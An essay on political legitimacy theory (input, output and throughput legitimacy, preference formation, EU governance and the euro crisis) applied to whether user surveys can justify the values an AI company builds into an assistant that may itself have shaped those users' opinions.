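# Input, Output and Throughput Legitimacy: Can Process and Results Justify AI Values When AI Shapes Public Opinion?

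## What do input, output and throughput legitimacy mean?

Input, output and throughput legitimacy are three standards political scientists use to judge whether people hold power rightfully. Input legitimacy requires decisions to respond to what citizens want, output legitimacy requires them to solve citizens' problems, and throughput legitimacy depends on the quality of the decision-making process. The usual terms in debates about the European Union, input and output, come from Fritz Scharpf, and Vivien Schmidt argued for adding throughput. Both wrote about governments, but their terms also fit the newer questions of who has the right to decide an AI system's values and whether asking the public can confer that right.

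Suppose a company makes an AI assistant with tens of millions of users and wants public backing for the values it builds in. It surveys 10,000 people, and 58 per cent say that when a user brings up assisted dying, the assistant should present it as a personal choice and raise no moral objections. The company trains the next version to do so. But most of the respondents have used the current version for a year or more, and many have already discussed assisted dying with it. Some of the 58 per cent may hold their view because of those conversations.

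AI value-setting means both the choice of principles and behaviour that developers train an AI system to follow and the procedure used to make that choice, such as a survey. When public opinion informs an AI system's values and the system then influences public opinion, this creates a feedback loop. The loop can form even if the company in the example ran an honest survey and nobody there meant the assistant to persuade anyone.

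### Rightful power and the belief that it is rightful

Whether the survey makes the company's choice of values legitimate depends on what "legitimacy" means. An exercise of power has normative legitimacy if it is rightful, whatever people believe about it. Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among those subject to a power, that it is rightful, and researchers measure it through surveys or people's willingness to comply. The company could have either without the other. A polished report on the survey might convince users that the assistant's values are their own even if the questions steered every respondent towards one answer, and a careful, fair survey might leave users as suspicious as before.

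Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, argues that beliefs about legitimacy matter because they make people feel obliged to comply with policies that go against their interests or convictions, even when they could easily avoid the penalty. For example, a taxpayer might declare cash earnings that no inspector would ever find. Without this kind of compliance, a government would either fail to govern or have to turn the country into a police state. It follows, for Scharpf, that a policy needs stronger justification the more it cuts into things people care about, and very little if it raises general welfare and hurts no important interest. By that reasoning, a company owes its users hardly any justification for its AI assistant's default tone, but a good deal more for how the assistant handles assisted dying.

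This line of thought goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who, in Scharpf's account, traced the accepted justifications of rule to religion, tradition, legal form, ideology and charisma. Schmidt (2010) also builds on Weber in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, tying legitimacy to how far politics, processes and policies are "acceptable to and accepted by" citizens, who then comply voluntarily even against their own interests. The phrase covers both senses of legitimacy. Whether something is "accepted by" citizens is a factual matter that a pollster could investigate. "Acceptable to" could mean what citizens have good reason to accept, though Schmidt roots it in each country's culture, history and values, which brings it back towards what people in fact believe.

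Perceived legitimacy is also hard to measure. Scharpf (2007), in *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy*, gives little weight to Eurobarometer, the regular opinion survey across the Union, because what people profess is only loosely connected to what they do. Observing compliance directly is also unreliable, since people may comply out of fear. He thinks political behaviour that carries no penalty is better evidence, such as falling turnout, large swings of voters between parties and the growth of radical parties. Usage figures for an AI assistant have the same problem as compliance. People may keep using it because it is handy or because their employer pays for it, without considering whether its values are rightful.

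### Where the vocabulary comes from

The terms "input" and "output" come from David Easton, a political scientist at the University of Chicago who described politics as a system that interacts with its environment, much as a biologist describes an organism. He first sketched the general model in 1957; Easton (2015), *An Approach to the Analysis of Political System*, is a Russian translation of that work. Easton defined the political system as the activities that lead to binding decisions for a society. Its environment includes the economy, culture and population. Two kinds of input keep the system going. Demands are what people want the authorities to settle, and support is people's readiness to stand behind the political community, the rules of the game and the current government. The system converts these inputs into outputs, meaning decisions and policies, which change both the system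 and the environment that gives rise to the next demands.

Two details of Easton's model bear on the survey example. First, he noticed that some demands start inside the political system, such as a call to even out representation between town and country districts. He named these "withinputs" and held that, strictly speaking, they are not inputs. Second, he explained why support can outlast disappointment. Satisfying people's demands produces support, but so does politicisation, his term for how people learn their society's political norms, from childhood on, through reward and punishment. Support builds up into a reserve. American workers, he observed, kept backing the Democratic Party although most of the bills it promoted did little to meet their demands. Easton therefore recognised that a political system helps to produce the support it depends on. He did not treat this as a defect, because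 he wanted to explain how political systems survive and left aside whether they deserve to.

Scharpf turned the scheme into a set of standards by linking it to Abraham Lincoln's phrase "government of the people, by the people, for the people." Input legitimacy comes from government *by* the people, in which decisions respond to citizens' expressed preferences. Output legitimacy comes from government *for* the people, in which decisions solve common problems and serve common interests. Scharpf regards the two together as the core of democratic legitimacy and writes that democratic countries differ in how much they rely on each.

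Schmidt objected that this left out what happens between the demand and the decision, which Easton had mostly left unexamined. She defined throughput legitimacy as coming from the quality of that process, meaning whether it runs efficiently, whether someone answers for the decisions, whether citizens can find out what is going on, and whether organised groups of citizens can gain access and be heard. She added government *with* the people to Lincoln's government of, by and for the people.

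In the survey example, the company meets the input standard if the new version presents assisted dying the way most respondents wanted. It meets the output standard if people who raise the subject get accurate and humane help and nobody in despair comes to harm. The throughput standard concerns whether the company published its questions, how it weighed the answers, whether hospices and disability groups had a say, and who would be accountable if the company quietly dropped a result it disliked.

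The boundaries between the standards are blurry, as Schmidt concedes. In her account, a campaigning group contributes to throughput when it helps make a decision, to input when it brings its members' concerns to the institutions from outside, and perhaps even to output if its recommendations become policy. A hospice association that fills in the company's survey supplies input, but it contributes to throughput if the company lets it help write the questions.

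### Why the European Union

The standards took shape around the European Union, an association of states that make some of their laws in common. When Scharpf and Schmidt were writing, between 2003 and 2010, national governments had to agree unanimously on the Union's founding treaties, and every national parliament had to ratify them. For much other legislation, the European Commission, the Union's executive, drafted proposals and sent them to the Council, where the national governments sit, and to the European Parliament, whose members citizens elect directly. The European Central Bank ran monetary policy for the countries that use the euro. The European Court of Justice interpreted the treaties, and member states could overturn its interpretations only by unanimously amending the text. Citizens could vote for a national government and for a member of the European Parliament, but, as Schmidt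 points out, there was no European government for them to vote in or out.

Anger at a European rule therefore tends to fall on national governments instead of the Union. Scharpf's example is the scare over BSE, or mad cow disease, which he says the Union had badly mishandled. National governments had to carry out the mass slaughter of healthy cattle and call the police when protesters tried to block it, and two national ministers resigned as voters turned against them. Because input from European voters is so weak, Scharpf gives output more weight in justifying the Union. A company that sets the values of an AI system is in an even weaker position. Customers can leave and legislators can regulate it, but users cannot vote out its managers, and it has no elected national governments to lend it authority.

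### Where preferences come from

The company in the example does well on the input standard, since it asked people what they wanted and then did it. But the respondents had already talked with the assistant, and those conversations may have shaped their preferences. The input standard doesn't address this concern because it only compares the decision with the preferences. The origin-based criterion does, because it requires people to have formed their preferences independently of the power that those preferences serve to justify.

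Either test can be met without the other. If the company follows the survey to the letter but its assistant produced the majority, the decision has input legitimacy but the preferences fail the origin criterion. If the company surveys only people who have never used an AI system and then ignores their answers, the preferences meet the origin criterion but the decision has no input legitimacy. The origin criterion excludes only preferences that political scientists call "endogenous", meaning that the institutions supposed to respond to them have partly produced them. Views on assisted dying that respondents took from parents, priests or newspapers still meet the criterion, because none of these is the power that the survey is meant to justify.

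The American political scientist Murray Edelman (1973) raised this objection to the input-output model in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*. He argued that government creates wants and beliefs as well as reflecting them, and that it keeps its tie to the voice of the people "largely by influencing what the voice says." He thought people find systems theory comforting because it presents policy as following their wishes. One of his examples is a poll in which virtually all Americans see the People's Republic of China as their eternal enemy. Edelman would treat this result as a response to particular stimuli, and would ask how it changes after the president visits China and television shows beautiful cities and friendly faces. In another example, people accept gas and electricity price increases from a public commission that they would protest if the companies imposed them unsupervised.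 He concluded that the process is potentially antidemocratic to the extent that government creates the wants it then serves, whether or not officials intend this.

Edelman did not think that all politics works this way. Residents of a slum who want a traffic light, for example, know whether they have got one. He thought public action shapes belief most easily where the facts are ambiguous and many people are anxious. The values of an AI assistant seem closer to this case, because few users could say exactly what the company changed or what difference it made to them.

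Scharpf also acknowledges this difficulty in a footnote, but does not think it fatal to input legitimacy. He grants that elections express preferences crudely and that governments have many ways of influencing public opinion. But others try to influence it too, and governments cannot know in advance which results of a decision voters will hold against them at the next election. Voters need not be fair about this, as the French prime minister Lionel Jospin found out. This uncertainty gives governments a strong reason to consider a wide range of interests before they decide. The defence depends on governments having rivals in shaping opinion and being unable to predict how voters will judge them, and a company that surveys its own users does not automatically face either condition.

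In philosophy, the best-known form of the origin-based criterion comes from Bernard Williams, an English moral philosopher. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, states Williams's Critical Theory Principle as the requirement that acceptance of a justification for a power relation ought not to be the product of that same coercive power. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, describes the danger that acceptance is merely "an artefact of power", and reports that Williams responded to it by asking whether the ruled would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. The absence of complaint does not settle the matter either, because people can be "drilled by coercive power into accepting its exercise", a remark by Williams quoted in *The Basic Legitimation Demand* (2015), a *Political Studies* article on his work. Williams had coercion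 in mind throughout. An AI company cannot jail anyone, and where its assistant changes opinions it does so through conversations that users seek out, so someone who accepts his principle for states could still doubt that it applies to the company's survey.

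## Must preferences be free of influence to confer legitimacy?

The case for an origin-based criterion does not depend on coercion. Imagine a governor who wants to build a dam. He owns the province's only radio station and approves its schoolbooks, and for five years both promise that the dam will end floods and poverty. Then he holds a vote. He threatens nobody and counts the ballots honestly, 80 per cent vote yes, and he starts building because, he says, the people want it. The argument that this vote gives him no right to build goes like this:

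1. Someone who justifies a decision by pointing to what people want is claiming that their wants carry weight of their own, apart from the wants of whoever is deciding.
2. If the decider produced those wants, people have them because the decider wanted them to. Had the decider wanted the opposite, so would they.
3. The decision and the public's wants would therefore have matched whatever the decider chose.
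4. A match that would have occurred whatever the decider chose gives no reason to think this choice more rightful than any other.
5. So a decision gains no legitimacy from following wants that the decider produced.

The governor easily meets the input standard, but if the argument is sound, meeting it doesn't show that his decision is legitimate. The dam may still be a good idea, and he could defend it with flood records.

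Premise 2 is the most doubtful. Suppose a health ministry publishes evidence that smoke in pubs harms bar staff, support for a smoking ban rises from 40 to 65 per cent, and the ministry cites the new figure when it brings in the ban. The ministry changed people's minds, but it could not have persuaded them of the opposite view as easily, because the evidence supported a ban. Also, 40 per cent of people already wanted the ban. The argument works against a ruler who can steer opinion in any direction, but it does not show that every influence stops a preference from conferring legitimacy. Anyone who wants that stronger conclusion has to account for how people in democracies form their preferences.

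### Loose attitudes and definite preferences

The political scientist Larry Bartels doubts that most people have definite preferences about policy. In *Is "Popular Rule" Possible?* (2003), he argues that citizens have "attitudes but not preferences", a distinction he takes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Attitudes are real but loose, such as a dislike of communists or a sense of fair play. Preferences, in his sense, would be complete and consistent enough for a government to tell from them what the public wants. Several attitudes may bear on the same question, and the wording of the question affects which of them comes to mind. Psychologists call the result a framing effect.

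His first example is an experiment that Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published in 1950. They asked half of a national sample whether the United States should let communist newspaper reporters come in and send back the news as they saw it, and 36 per cent said yes. They first asked the other half whether a communist country like Russia should let American reporters in, and 90 per cent said yes. That question had reminded people of reciprocity, and 73 per cent then said yes to communist reporters in the United States.

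Bartels asks which figure a referendum on the matter should reflect. He suspects that most observers would choose 73 per cent, because it takes into account a consideration that people themselves find relevant once someone mentions it. But other reminders might move the figure again, and he knows of no rule for deciding which set of reminders is right.

Bartels finds the same looseness in opinions on abortion as on more remote questions. In a 1996 survey about 40 per cent of Americans said the law should always let a woman obtain an abortion as a matter of personal choice. A year later 39 per cent of those same people favoured a ban on certain late-term abortions. The looseness also appears in real votes. In 1997 Houston's city council had to word a referendum on its own affirmative action programmes. Polls suggested that voters would agree to ban "preferential treatment", so the council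 asked them whether to ban affirmative action in city contracting and hiring. The legal effect was the same, and voters said no by 55 to 45.

Nobody ran the Houston vote with the other wording, so the polls are the only evidence that it would have gone differently. Bartels grants that citizens have meaningful values, and more than a quarter of the reminded group still didn't agree to let the communist reporters in. But if Bartels is right, there is no opinion unaffected by framing for a more careful pollster to find, which is a problem for any origin test that depends on finding one.

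### How much influence, and on whom?

Many scholars of democracy compare what representatives do with what surveys report the public wants, and count a close match as a sign that democracy is working. Druckman (2013), in *Pathologies of Studying Public Opinion, Political Communication, and Democratic Responsiveness*, criticizes them for ignoring how people formed their survey answers. The usual defence is that individual errors are random and cancel out across a large population, but Druckman argues that they often don't. News coverage and political messages can push many people in the same direction at once, and averaging their answers does not remove that effect.

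He then looks for a standard for good opinions that political messages don't affect. A good opinion might be one that is informed, fits with a person's other opinions, or rests on values, strong arguments or party loyalty. He finds that political communication affects all five. Values seem the least likely to be affected, yet public debate over gay rights influenced which values people applied to the subject.

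An experiment by Druckman and his colleagues comes close to reproducing premise 2. They randomly assigned people to read a strong argument either for or against universal health care, then gave them the opposite argument at the end of the month. Participants who read nothing in between had forgotten the first argument and followed the second. Others read the first message again in the second and third weeks, or chose their own reading in those weeks and picked material that agreed with the first message. Both of these groups rejected the opposite argument. Because the first message was assigned at random, the researchers could infer that these people would have held to the other side if they had read the other argument first.

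That result depends on how one-sided the month's reading was. People do not simply follow whatever they hear. In another of Druckman's studies, on a state-owned casino, people who read one argument they found strong, about economic benefits, supported the casino much more than people who read two arguments they found weak. Many framing effects also fade quickly when nobody repeats the message.

Political economists have tended to assume a much simpler account, in which preferences come from people's place in society and then drive politics, according to Ahrens's (2024) review, *The impact of public opinion on voting and policymaking*. He calls this account exogenous. For example, a worker who fears losing her job wants better unemployment benefits, votes for the party that promises them, and gets them if the party wins and keeps its word. A good deal of evidence supports this account. Public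 opinion and policy move together, and several studies of trends over time have found that shifts in opinion predict later changes in policy and not the reverse. Most of this research is observational, however, and Ahrens warns that a correlation could also arise because policies and parties influence citizens.

On the endogenous account, few people know enough to have formed their own view on issues such as the rules of unemployment insurance. They rely on core beliefs, such as egalitarianism or attachment to a party, and on what politicians they trust tell them. In one experiment that Ahrens cites, American legislators sent constituents official letters whose policy positions researchers had varied at random. Constituents moved towards the letter's position even when the letter gave no reasons and the position contradicted their earlier beliefs. In Denmark, the Liberals and the Danish People's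 Party unexpectedly reversed their stance on unemployment insurance overnight. Their supporters became more hostile to the insurance, while supporters of other parties did not.

Ahrens concludes that parties can lead their voters only so far. People follow less if they are well informed or if their core beliefs or material interests conflict with the party's position. Core beliefs mostly form in childhood, adolescence and early adulthood, and change slowly after that. He describes public opinion as an "elastic corridor" that parties can move around in and sometimes widen, but they lose support if they leave it. The corridor is narrow on prominent, easily understood issues and wide on obscure or complicated ones, such as the rules for corporate takeovers. By this reasoning, public opinion would constrain an AI company fairly tightly on assisted dying, which many people have thought about for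 reasons of their own, but hardly at all on how often an assistant should volunteer a counter-argument.

### Representatives who help to create interests

Lisa Disch, a political theorist at the University of Michigan, describes a "dilemma of democratic competence" in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011). Researchers expect governments to respond to citizens' preferences, but they find that those preferences depend on context, including the messages of self-interested politicians. Disch thinks the dilemma disappears if scholars stop expecting preferences to exist before politics begins.

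*Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox* cites research on how citizens learn, which found that political groups form and define their interests in response to proposals that representatives make "from the top down". Suppose tenants across a city have separate complaints about damp, a lost deposit and a rent increase. A candidate proposes a rent board and starts speaking for "renters". Some of these tenants now think of themselves as renters for the first time, and they want a rent board. The candidate helped create that shared interest, but the tenants' problems existed before her proposal.

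Disch therefore needs another way to tell a representative from a manipulator, since both shape what people want. She uses what she calls reflexivity, a property of the political system as a whole rather than of any one politician. It is roughly the extent to which the system prompts people to examine and contest the claims others make on their behalf. The candidate does well on this measure if landlords, rival parties and dissatisfied tenants can all challenge her in public, while the governor does badly because he owns the radio station.

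Other theorists reject responsiveness as the measure of democracy for their own reasons. In *The Two Cultures of Democratic Theory* (2015), Andrew Sabl finds that empirical political scientists, especially those who study American politics, often treat the match between policy and public opinion as a key sign of democratic quality and cite "democratic theory" in support. Normative theorists, he finds, "all but universally reject" this standard and propose very different ones. Scott Althaus similarly denies, in *False Starts, Dead Ends, and New Opportunities in Public Opinion Research*, that citizens' policy preferences are the main concern of mainstream democratic theory.

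If Sabl is right, few theorists hold the position that the example of the governor's dam refutes. The example does count against treating a favourable poll as sufficient for legitimacy, as a company would if it surveyed its users and then declared its assistant's values democratic. But Sabl also thinks theorists should have more respect for ordinary citizens' existing opinions, even those formed in imperfect circumstances. A theorist who dismisses every opinion with a doubtful origin may be left with no public opinion to weigh against the wishes of the powerful.

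### Three strengths of origin test

The main question is therefore how much influence an origin test should forbid. A no-influence test would accept only preferences that nobody else had shaped. An independence test, which is the origin-based criterion as this reference defines it, would accept any preference that the power that seeks authority had no part in forming. A reflection test would exclude only influence that people would reject if they knew of it. Williams offers a version of the reflection test in his book *Truth and Truthfulness*, which Newey identifies as the source of his later thinking about legitimacy. Williams asks there, in substance, whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it.

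If preferences had to be free of influence to confer legitimacy, those shaped by schooling would not count. Children learn to read, count and argue from other people, and they pick up many of their core beliefs at the same time. Preferences shaped by campaigns and propaganda would also fail, so the test cannot distinguish schooling from propaganda. If Bartels is right that even the order of two questions can double support for a policy, no survey or election has recorded a preference that would pass.

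The independence test is more discriminating, but its result depends on how narrowly one defines the power in question. If that power is the state, everyone who went to a state school fails, because the state helped to form their beliefs. Nearly everyone passes if it is the present government, since a voter of fifty, for example, formed most of her core beliefs under earlier governments. Defenders of a power will choose the definition that suits them. An AI company could say that an earlier version of its assistant, or a competitor's assistant, had done the persuading.

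Party campaigns pose a bigger problem for the independence test. A party seeks the authority to govern, and it wins some of its votes by changing people's minds. Applied strictly, the test would discount the votes of everyone the winning party had persuaded. A party that won by persuading people would then have less right to govern than one that won without persuading anyone. The test would also discount the renters' votes for Disch's candidate because she was the first to speak for them. Almost no one who believes in elections could accept these results.

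The independence test correctly rejects preferences shaped by the governor's propaganda, but only because he owns the station. If his brother-in-law owned it and broadcast the same programmes without being told to, the listeners' preferences would pass. The test is therefore too lenient about propaganda from a regime's friends, as well as too strict about campaigns.

The reflection test handles schooling better. If adults learned how school had shaped them, most would keep their arithmetic and probably a good part of their civics, but they might well be furious about a history textbook that left out a massacre. The test can therefore reject one lesson without rejecting schooling. It also works for campaigns, because voters know that candidates are trying to win them over. A supporter of the Danish Liberals who learned that she had turned against unemployment insurance because her party did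 might accept this because she thinks the party knows more about it than she does, which is one of the motives Ahrens reports for following a party. She might also be embarrassed and reconsider. The test allows either response, and it seems right to leave the decision to her.

The reflection test has difficulty with propaganda. Many of the governor's listeners would resent finding out that he had kept critics off the air for five years, but the most thoroughly persuaded listener would say that he was right to protect the province from liars. Her preference for the dam would then pass the test, even though the broadcasts gave her the standard by which she judges them. Druckman's health care experiment suggests that this worry is realistic, since participants who had repeatedly heard the same side argued against a message they would otherwise have found convincing. The evidence is only indirect,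 because the experiment did not test what people would think once they knew how their opinions had formed.

The remedy is to borrow a requirement from the independence test. People need to be able to judge how they were influenced using information and arguments that the power in question does not control, for the same reason that nobody should be judge in their own case. The governor then fails even if every listener approves of him, because nobody in the province could have heard the other side. Ordinary campaigns pass where rival parties and a free press can answer them, which is close to Scharpf's reason for trusting elections even though governments influence opinion. The brother-in-law now fails too, provided that "control" includes control by an ally who shuts everyone else out.

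Of the three tests, then, the reflection test holds up, with that condition attached. Failing the independence test is still grounds for suspicion. When a power seeking approval has helped form the opinions it cites, it has the burden of showing that people would accept the influence if they knew about it. This position fits the numbered argument better than a ban on all influence would. Premise 2 holds where a ruler could have produced the opposite opinion, which is easiest when people hear nobody else.

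A drawback of the reflection test is that it depends on what people would think in circumstances that may never arise. An AI company could partly answer that question. If experiments showed that its assistant changes people's views on assisted dying, it could tell a random half of its respondents so, explain by how much and in which direction, and then ask all of them what the assistant should say. A large drop in support among the informed half would suggest that the original 58 per cent included many people who would not endorse how they had formed their view. But the explanation is itself a frame, as Bartels would point out, and a company that wrote its own could soften it until it no longer changed the answers, so someone else would have to write it.

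## When can good results make up for weak participation?

A company that doubted its own survey could defend its assistant by its results instead. It might point out that people who ask about assisted dying get accurate information, that doctors approve of the answers, and that nobody has come to harm. Defenders of the European Union have long argued this way because European voters have so little control over its decisions. Scharpf accepts that good results can largely justify a policy, but only when it leaves people's strongest interests alone and elected politicians can step in if things go wrong. The reasons for these limits start with the many assumptions behind input legitimacy.

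### What majority rule takes for granted

Scharpf bases input legitimacy on trust that institutions will keep governments responsive to people's "manifest preferences", the ones they express, for example by voting. He connects this tradition with the eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who equated the common good with the general will of the people. If responsiveness were all that mattered, small communities should govern themselves by direct vote, and large ones should copy the British system, in which a majority governs and voters can easily see whom to blame.

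Condorcet's jury theorem gives a mathematical reason to think that a majority might be a good guide to the common good. Scharpf (2012) points out in *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity* that Rousseau anticipated the theorem by several decades. It assumes that a question has an objectively right answer, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and that people vote sincerely and independently. If 101 people vote and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Druckman's warning about messages that push many people the same way applies here too. If all 101 take their opinion from one radio station that is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is also right only 60 per cent of the time. So even someone who valued public opinion purely as a way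 of finding the right answer would have to care where the opinions came from.

Majorities can also go wrong because they don't care about everyone else. Scharpf argues that majority rule is legitimate only among people who see themselves as one political community. Otherwise a minority has no reason to accept the decisions of a majority that may be hostile to it. He gives Northern Ireland, Kosovo and Cyprus as examples. Voters and their representatives must also be willing to look beyond their own interests to the common good. Many theorists hope that public debate will bring this about, since a politician can hardly defend a subsidy by saying it will enrich his friends. Scharpf finds this hope hard to reconcile with elections, because campaigns are a poor setting for seeking the truth and parties that want to win office may drop policies they believe in.

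When Scharpf was writing, the European Union had no Europe-wide media or party competition, and voters treated elections to the European Parliament as minor national elections. He therefore rejects majority rule as a remedy for weak participation. Without a stronger shared identity, he thinks, it would make the Union less legitimate. A company that surveys its users worldwide has a similar difficulty, because they have little in common besides the product. If 58 per cent of them want the assistant to present assisted dying as a personal choice, users in a country where most people disagree have no obvious reason to accept that result.

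### Restraining power and solving problems

Output legitimacy comes from a different tradition, which Scharpf traces to Aristotle, Montesquieu and the *Federalist Papers*, the essays by James Madison and others defending the United States Constitution. These writers feared both selfish rulers and majorities that might oppress everyone else. They wanted to divide power between several offices that answered to voters separately, some of which could block others, and to protect basic rights from all of them. Modern democracies have also set up courts, central banks and regulators that politicians cannot direct from day to day.

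A government must also solve problems that people can't solve alone, such as building sea walls, and this aim conflicts with restraint. Each extra body that can block a decision makes power harder to abuse, but also makes it harder to act. Scharpf contrasts Britain, where governments face few obstacles, with Germany, where so many bodies can block a decision that reform has been very difficult. British governments can respond quickly to a new problem if they use their power wisely, but they can also do more damage if they don't.

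Restraint is even stronger in the Union. Most laws need the agreement of the Commission, the Council and the Parliament, and officials then negotiate the details in specialised committees. Drawing on studies of these negotiations, Scharpf describes an informal rule that national representatives seem to follow. They give way on points that matter little at home, and the others let them hold out on anything that would cause an outcry there. As a result, the Union rarely overrides anyone's strongest interests, but it also fails to act where those interests conflict. For example, Scharpf says it could not regulate competition between member states over taxes on company profits. The Union's output legitimacy is therefore strong when judged by how well its power is restrained, but weak when judged by how well it solves problems.

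Scharpf also warns against confusing output legitimacy with "output satisfaction". Suppose a water authority rations water in a drought and a farmer loses his crop. No justification could satisfy him, but the authority can give him evidence that its rules and procedures generally lead to decisions that serve the whole region. For instance, it can show that it has to publish its measurements and cannot sell exemptions. Asking for this kind of evidence brings output legitimacy close to what Schmidt calls throughput. It also raises the standard for the company. Besides a good record on assisted dying, the company would have to show what would keep the answers good if worse ones earned more money.

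### How much justification does a policy need?

Scharpf's salience condition is that a policy needs stronger justification the more it cuts into things people care about. In 2012 he expressed this by calling legitimacy "relational", meaning that it depends on how strong an institution's claims are compared with how much it asks of people. An institution with weak claims can therefore avoid trouble by asking for little.

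This is the strongest argument for letting results make up for weak participation, and some writers have used it to defend the Union as it is. Scharpf reports that the political scientist Giandomenico Majone describes the Union as a "regulatory state" that makes rules to improve economic efficiency. It lacks significant powers to tax and spend, so it can't take much from one group to give to another. In Majone's view, efficient rules leave nobody significantly worse off, so they need no democratic input and politicians should not interfere with them. Andrew Moravcsik, another political scientist, makes a somewhat similar case that Scharpf considers less dogmatic. Moravcsik argues that much of what the Union does is uncontroversial and so has less need of democratic backing.

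Scharpf replies that efficient rules also produce losers. Opening up state monopolies such as telecommunications benefited many consumers but destroyed hundreds of thousands of jobs. Competition rules favour some firms over others, and free trade hurts producers whom tariffs used to protect. He grants that Majone and Moravcsik are right about much of the Union's history, because member governments broadly supported its market policies and the public tolerated them. His main point is that closer economic ties and the end of the Soviet bloc have since brought employment, social policy and security onto the Union's agenda, and people in every member state care a great deal about these subjects.

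He also denies that doing well on one standard can fully make up for doing badly on the other. He observes that all democratic constitutions combine the two, and that in all of them the institutions that answer to voters tend to have the upper hand. This is compatible with the salience condition. When a policy requires little of people, it needs little justification of any kind, and decent results may be enough. But those results don't replace consent, and the lack of it matters again as soon as the policy requires people to give up something they care about.

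### Who can overrule a central bank?

National democracies seem to offer a counterexample. Voters don't elect the central bank governors who set interest rates, which affect whether families can afford their mortgages. If citizens accept this at home, it is hard to see why they should object to independent bodies in the European Union. Scharpf names Majone and Moravcsik among those who make similar arguments.

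He thinks the comparison is misleading because elected politicians keep the last word over a national central bank. The bank is generally independent because a legislature passed a law that makes it so and sets out its purpose and the means it may use. If the bank's policies clashed for long enough with something most voters cared about, parliament could pass an ordinary law to reverse them or end the bank's independence. The bank's everyday decisions rest on output legitimacy, backed by the input legitimacy of a parliament that can overrule it. Even if parliament never uses this power, the bank's leaders have a reason to consider what the public will tolerate, because a hostile majority could change the law.

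This check is very weak in the Union. The governments that founded the monetary union wrote the European Central Bank's duty to keep prices stable into a treaty. Because treaty changes must be unanimous, a single country could block a reform that all the others wanted. According to Scharpf, this makes the bank more independent than any national central bank has been, including Germany's Bundesbank. Parliaments approved these arrangements at the start, which gives them some democratic backing. But Scharpf compares using that approval to justify later decisions with justifying current rulings on the United States Constitution by what the Founding Fathers agreed.

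The company in the survey example is like the national bank in that a parliament could pass a law on what AI assistants may say about assisted dying. But no parliament gave the company its job or told it what the job was for. A legislature that does nothing about a central bank leaves its own instructions in place, while one that does nothing about the company lets it choose its own purposes.

### The euro crisis

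The European Central Bank is also Scharpf's main example of how output legitimacy can fail. Countries that adopted the euro handed power over their interest rates and exchange rates to a bank that no electorate controlled. The justification was that a bank independent of politicians would serve everyone better. This argument relied on monetarist economics, the view that an economy will grow without inflation if an independent central bank keeps money stable and the government avoids large deficits.

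Scharpf calls this belief, as applied to the euro, the "monetarist fallacy". It may hold for a single country, whose central bank can set interest rates to suit conditions there, but the euro area had one rate for very different economies. Some economists, mainly American, had warned about this before the currency began. If the central bank sets the rate at 3 per cent, borrowing in a country with 1 per cent inflation costs about 2 per cent a year after inflation. In a country with 4 per cent inflation, debts lose value faster than interest builds up, so borrowers gain about 1 per cent a year. Cheap credit then pushes prices up further in the country where they are already rising fastest.

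In Scharpf's account, this is roughly what happened. The common interest rate was too high for Germany, which had low inflation and a long recession between 2001 and 2005. It was too low for Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy, where people borrowed heavily and property prices soared. All five came to depend on money from abroad. When the American bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, lending dried up, unemployment rose steeply and government deficits grew. By early 2010, investors doubted that Greece could pay its debts.

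Scharpf stresses that the bank did exactly what the treaty required, and that governments had adopted the treaty unanimously after much public debate. At first voters blamed their own governments, in Germany in 2005 and later in the five crisis countries. The effects of a common interest rate were less visible to them than a closed factory or a cut in benefits.

The rescue made European power visible. From May 2010 the euro governments lent money to countries that could no longer borrow cheaply, on condition that they cut budgets, laid off public employees and raised taxes on consumption. In May 2011 every party with a chance of governing Portugal had to promise to carry out the conditions whoever won the coming election. Greek governments had to follow detailed instructions on welfare and employment law, and could not hold a referendum. Citizens of both countries knew which leaders backed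 these policies, such as the German chancellor Angela Merkel, but could not vote them out. Parliaments in the lending countries had little choice either, since they received each rescue agreement as a package that was too risky to reject.

The Union now needed strong justification and had very little. Scharpf thought the appeal to results had lost most of its plausibility after two years of rescue measures. The appeal to participation was no better, because German or Finnish voters could authorise their governments to accept common rules but could not authorise sacrifices by Greeks. A regulation of November 2011 then extended the Union's control further. Under it, the Commission monitors each country's figures, such as house prices, private debt and unemployment. It can recommend changes and eventually impose penalties on euro countries unless a large majority of governments votes against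 them. Governments do not directly control most of these figures, and Scharpf notes that the regulation doesn't say which measures would keep house prices down.

Most European policymakers instead blamed governments that had spent too much. He admits that this explanation partly fits Greece, but points out that Ireland and Spain had reduced their public debt to far below the treaty's limit before the crisis. If the policymakers were right, the bank's record looks much better, but the rescue conditions still came from people whom Greek and Portuguese voters could not remove. That part of his argument holds even if his economics is wrong. He was writing in July 2012, while the rescue was still under way, and he left open whether it would succeed or be worth its cost.

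Scharpf preferred an orderly return to the looser currency arrangements of 1979 to 1999, but European policymakers had ruled that out. He therefore offered what he called a "somewhat cynical suggestion". If the Union could not strengthen its claims to legitimacy, it could make its policies less controversial. For example, the bank could lend to the crisis countries directly, so that taxpayers in other countries would no longer have to guarantee the loans. The governments of those other countries would then feel less pressure to insist on harsh cuts.

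This suggestion isn't entirely cynical, since milder cuts would have been easier on the Greeks and Portuguese. But lending through the central bank would also make the cost harder for taxpayers to see. This exposes an ambiguity in the salience condition, because a policy can be salient either because it affects people greatly or because they notice it. The European Court of Justice had large effects that drew little notice. In Scharpf's view, its rulings did much to make national economies more market-based, but through individual cases that hardly anyone followed. Low attention may be all an institution needs to be perceived as legitimate, but it can't settle whether the institution is legitimate in the normative sense, just as a tenant who overlooks an unfair charge on her bill still has a complaint against her landlord.

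The salience condition is therefore a better guide to normative legitimacy if it measures how a policy affects people, whether or not they notice. An AI company could change a hundred small habits of its assistant, each too minor for anyone to mention, and together they might alter how millions of people think about death or religion. If salience were measured by public attention, these changes would need almost no justification.

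### Do good results confer a right to rule?

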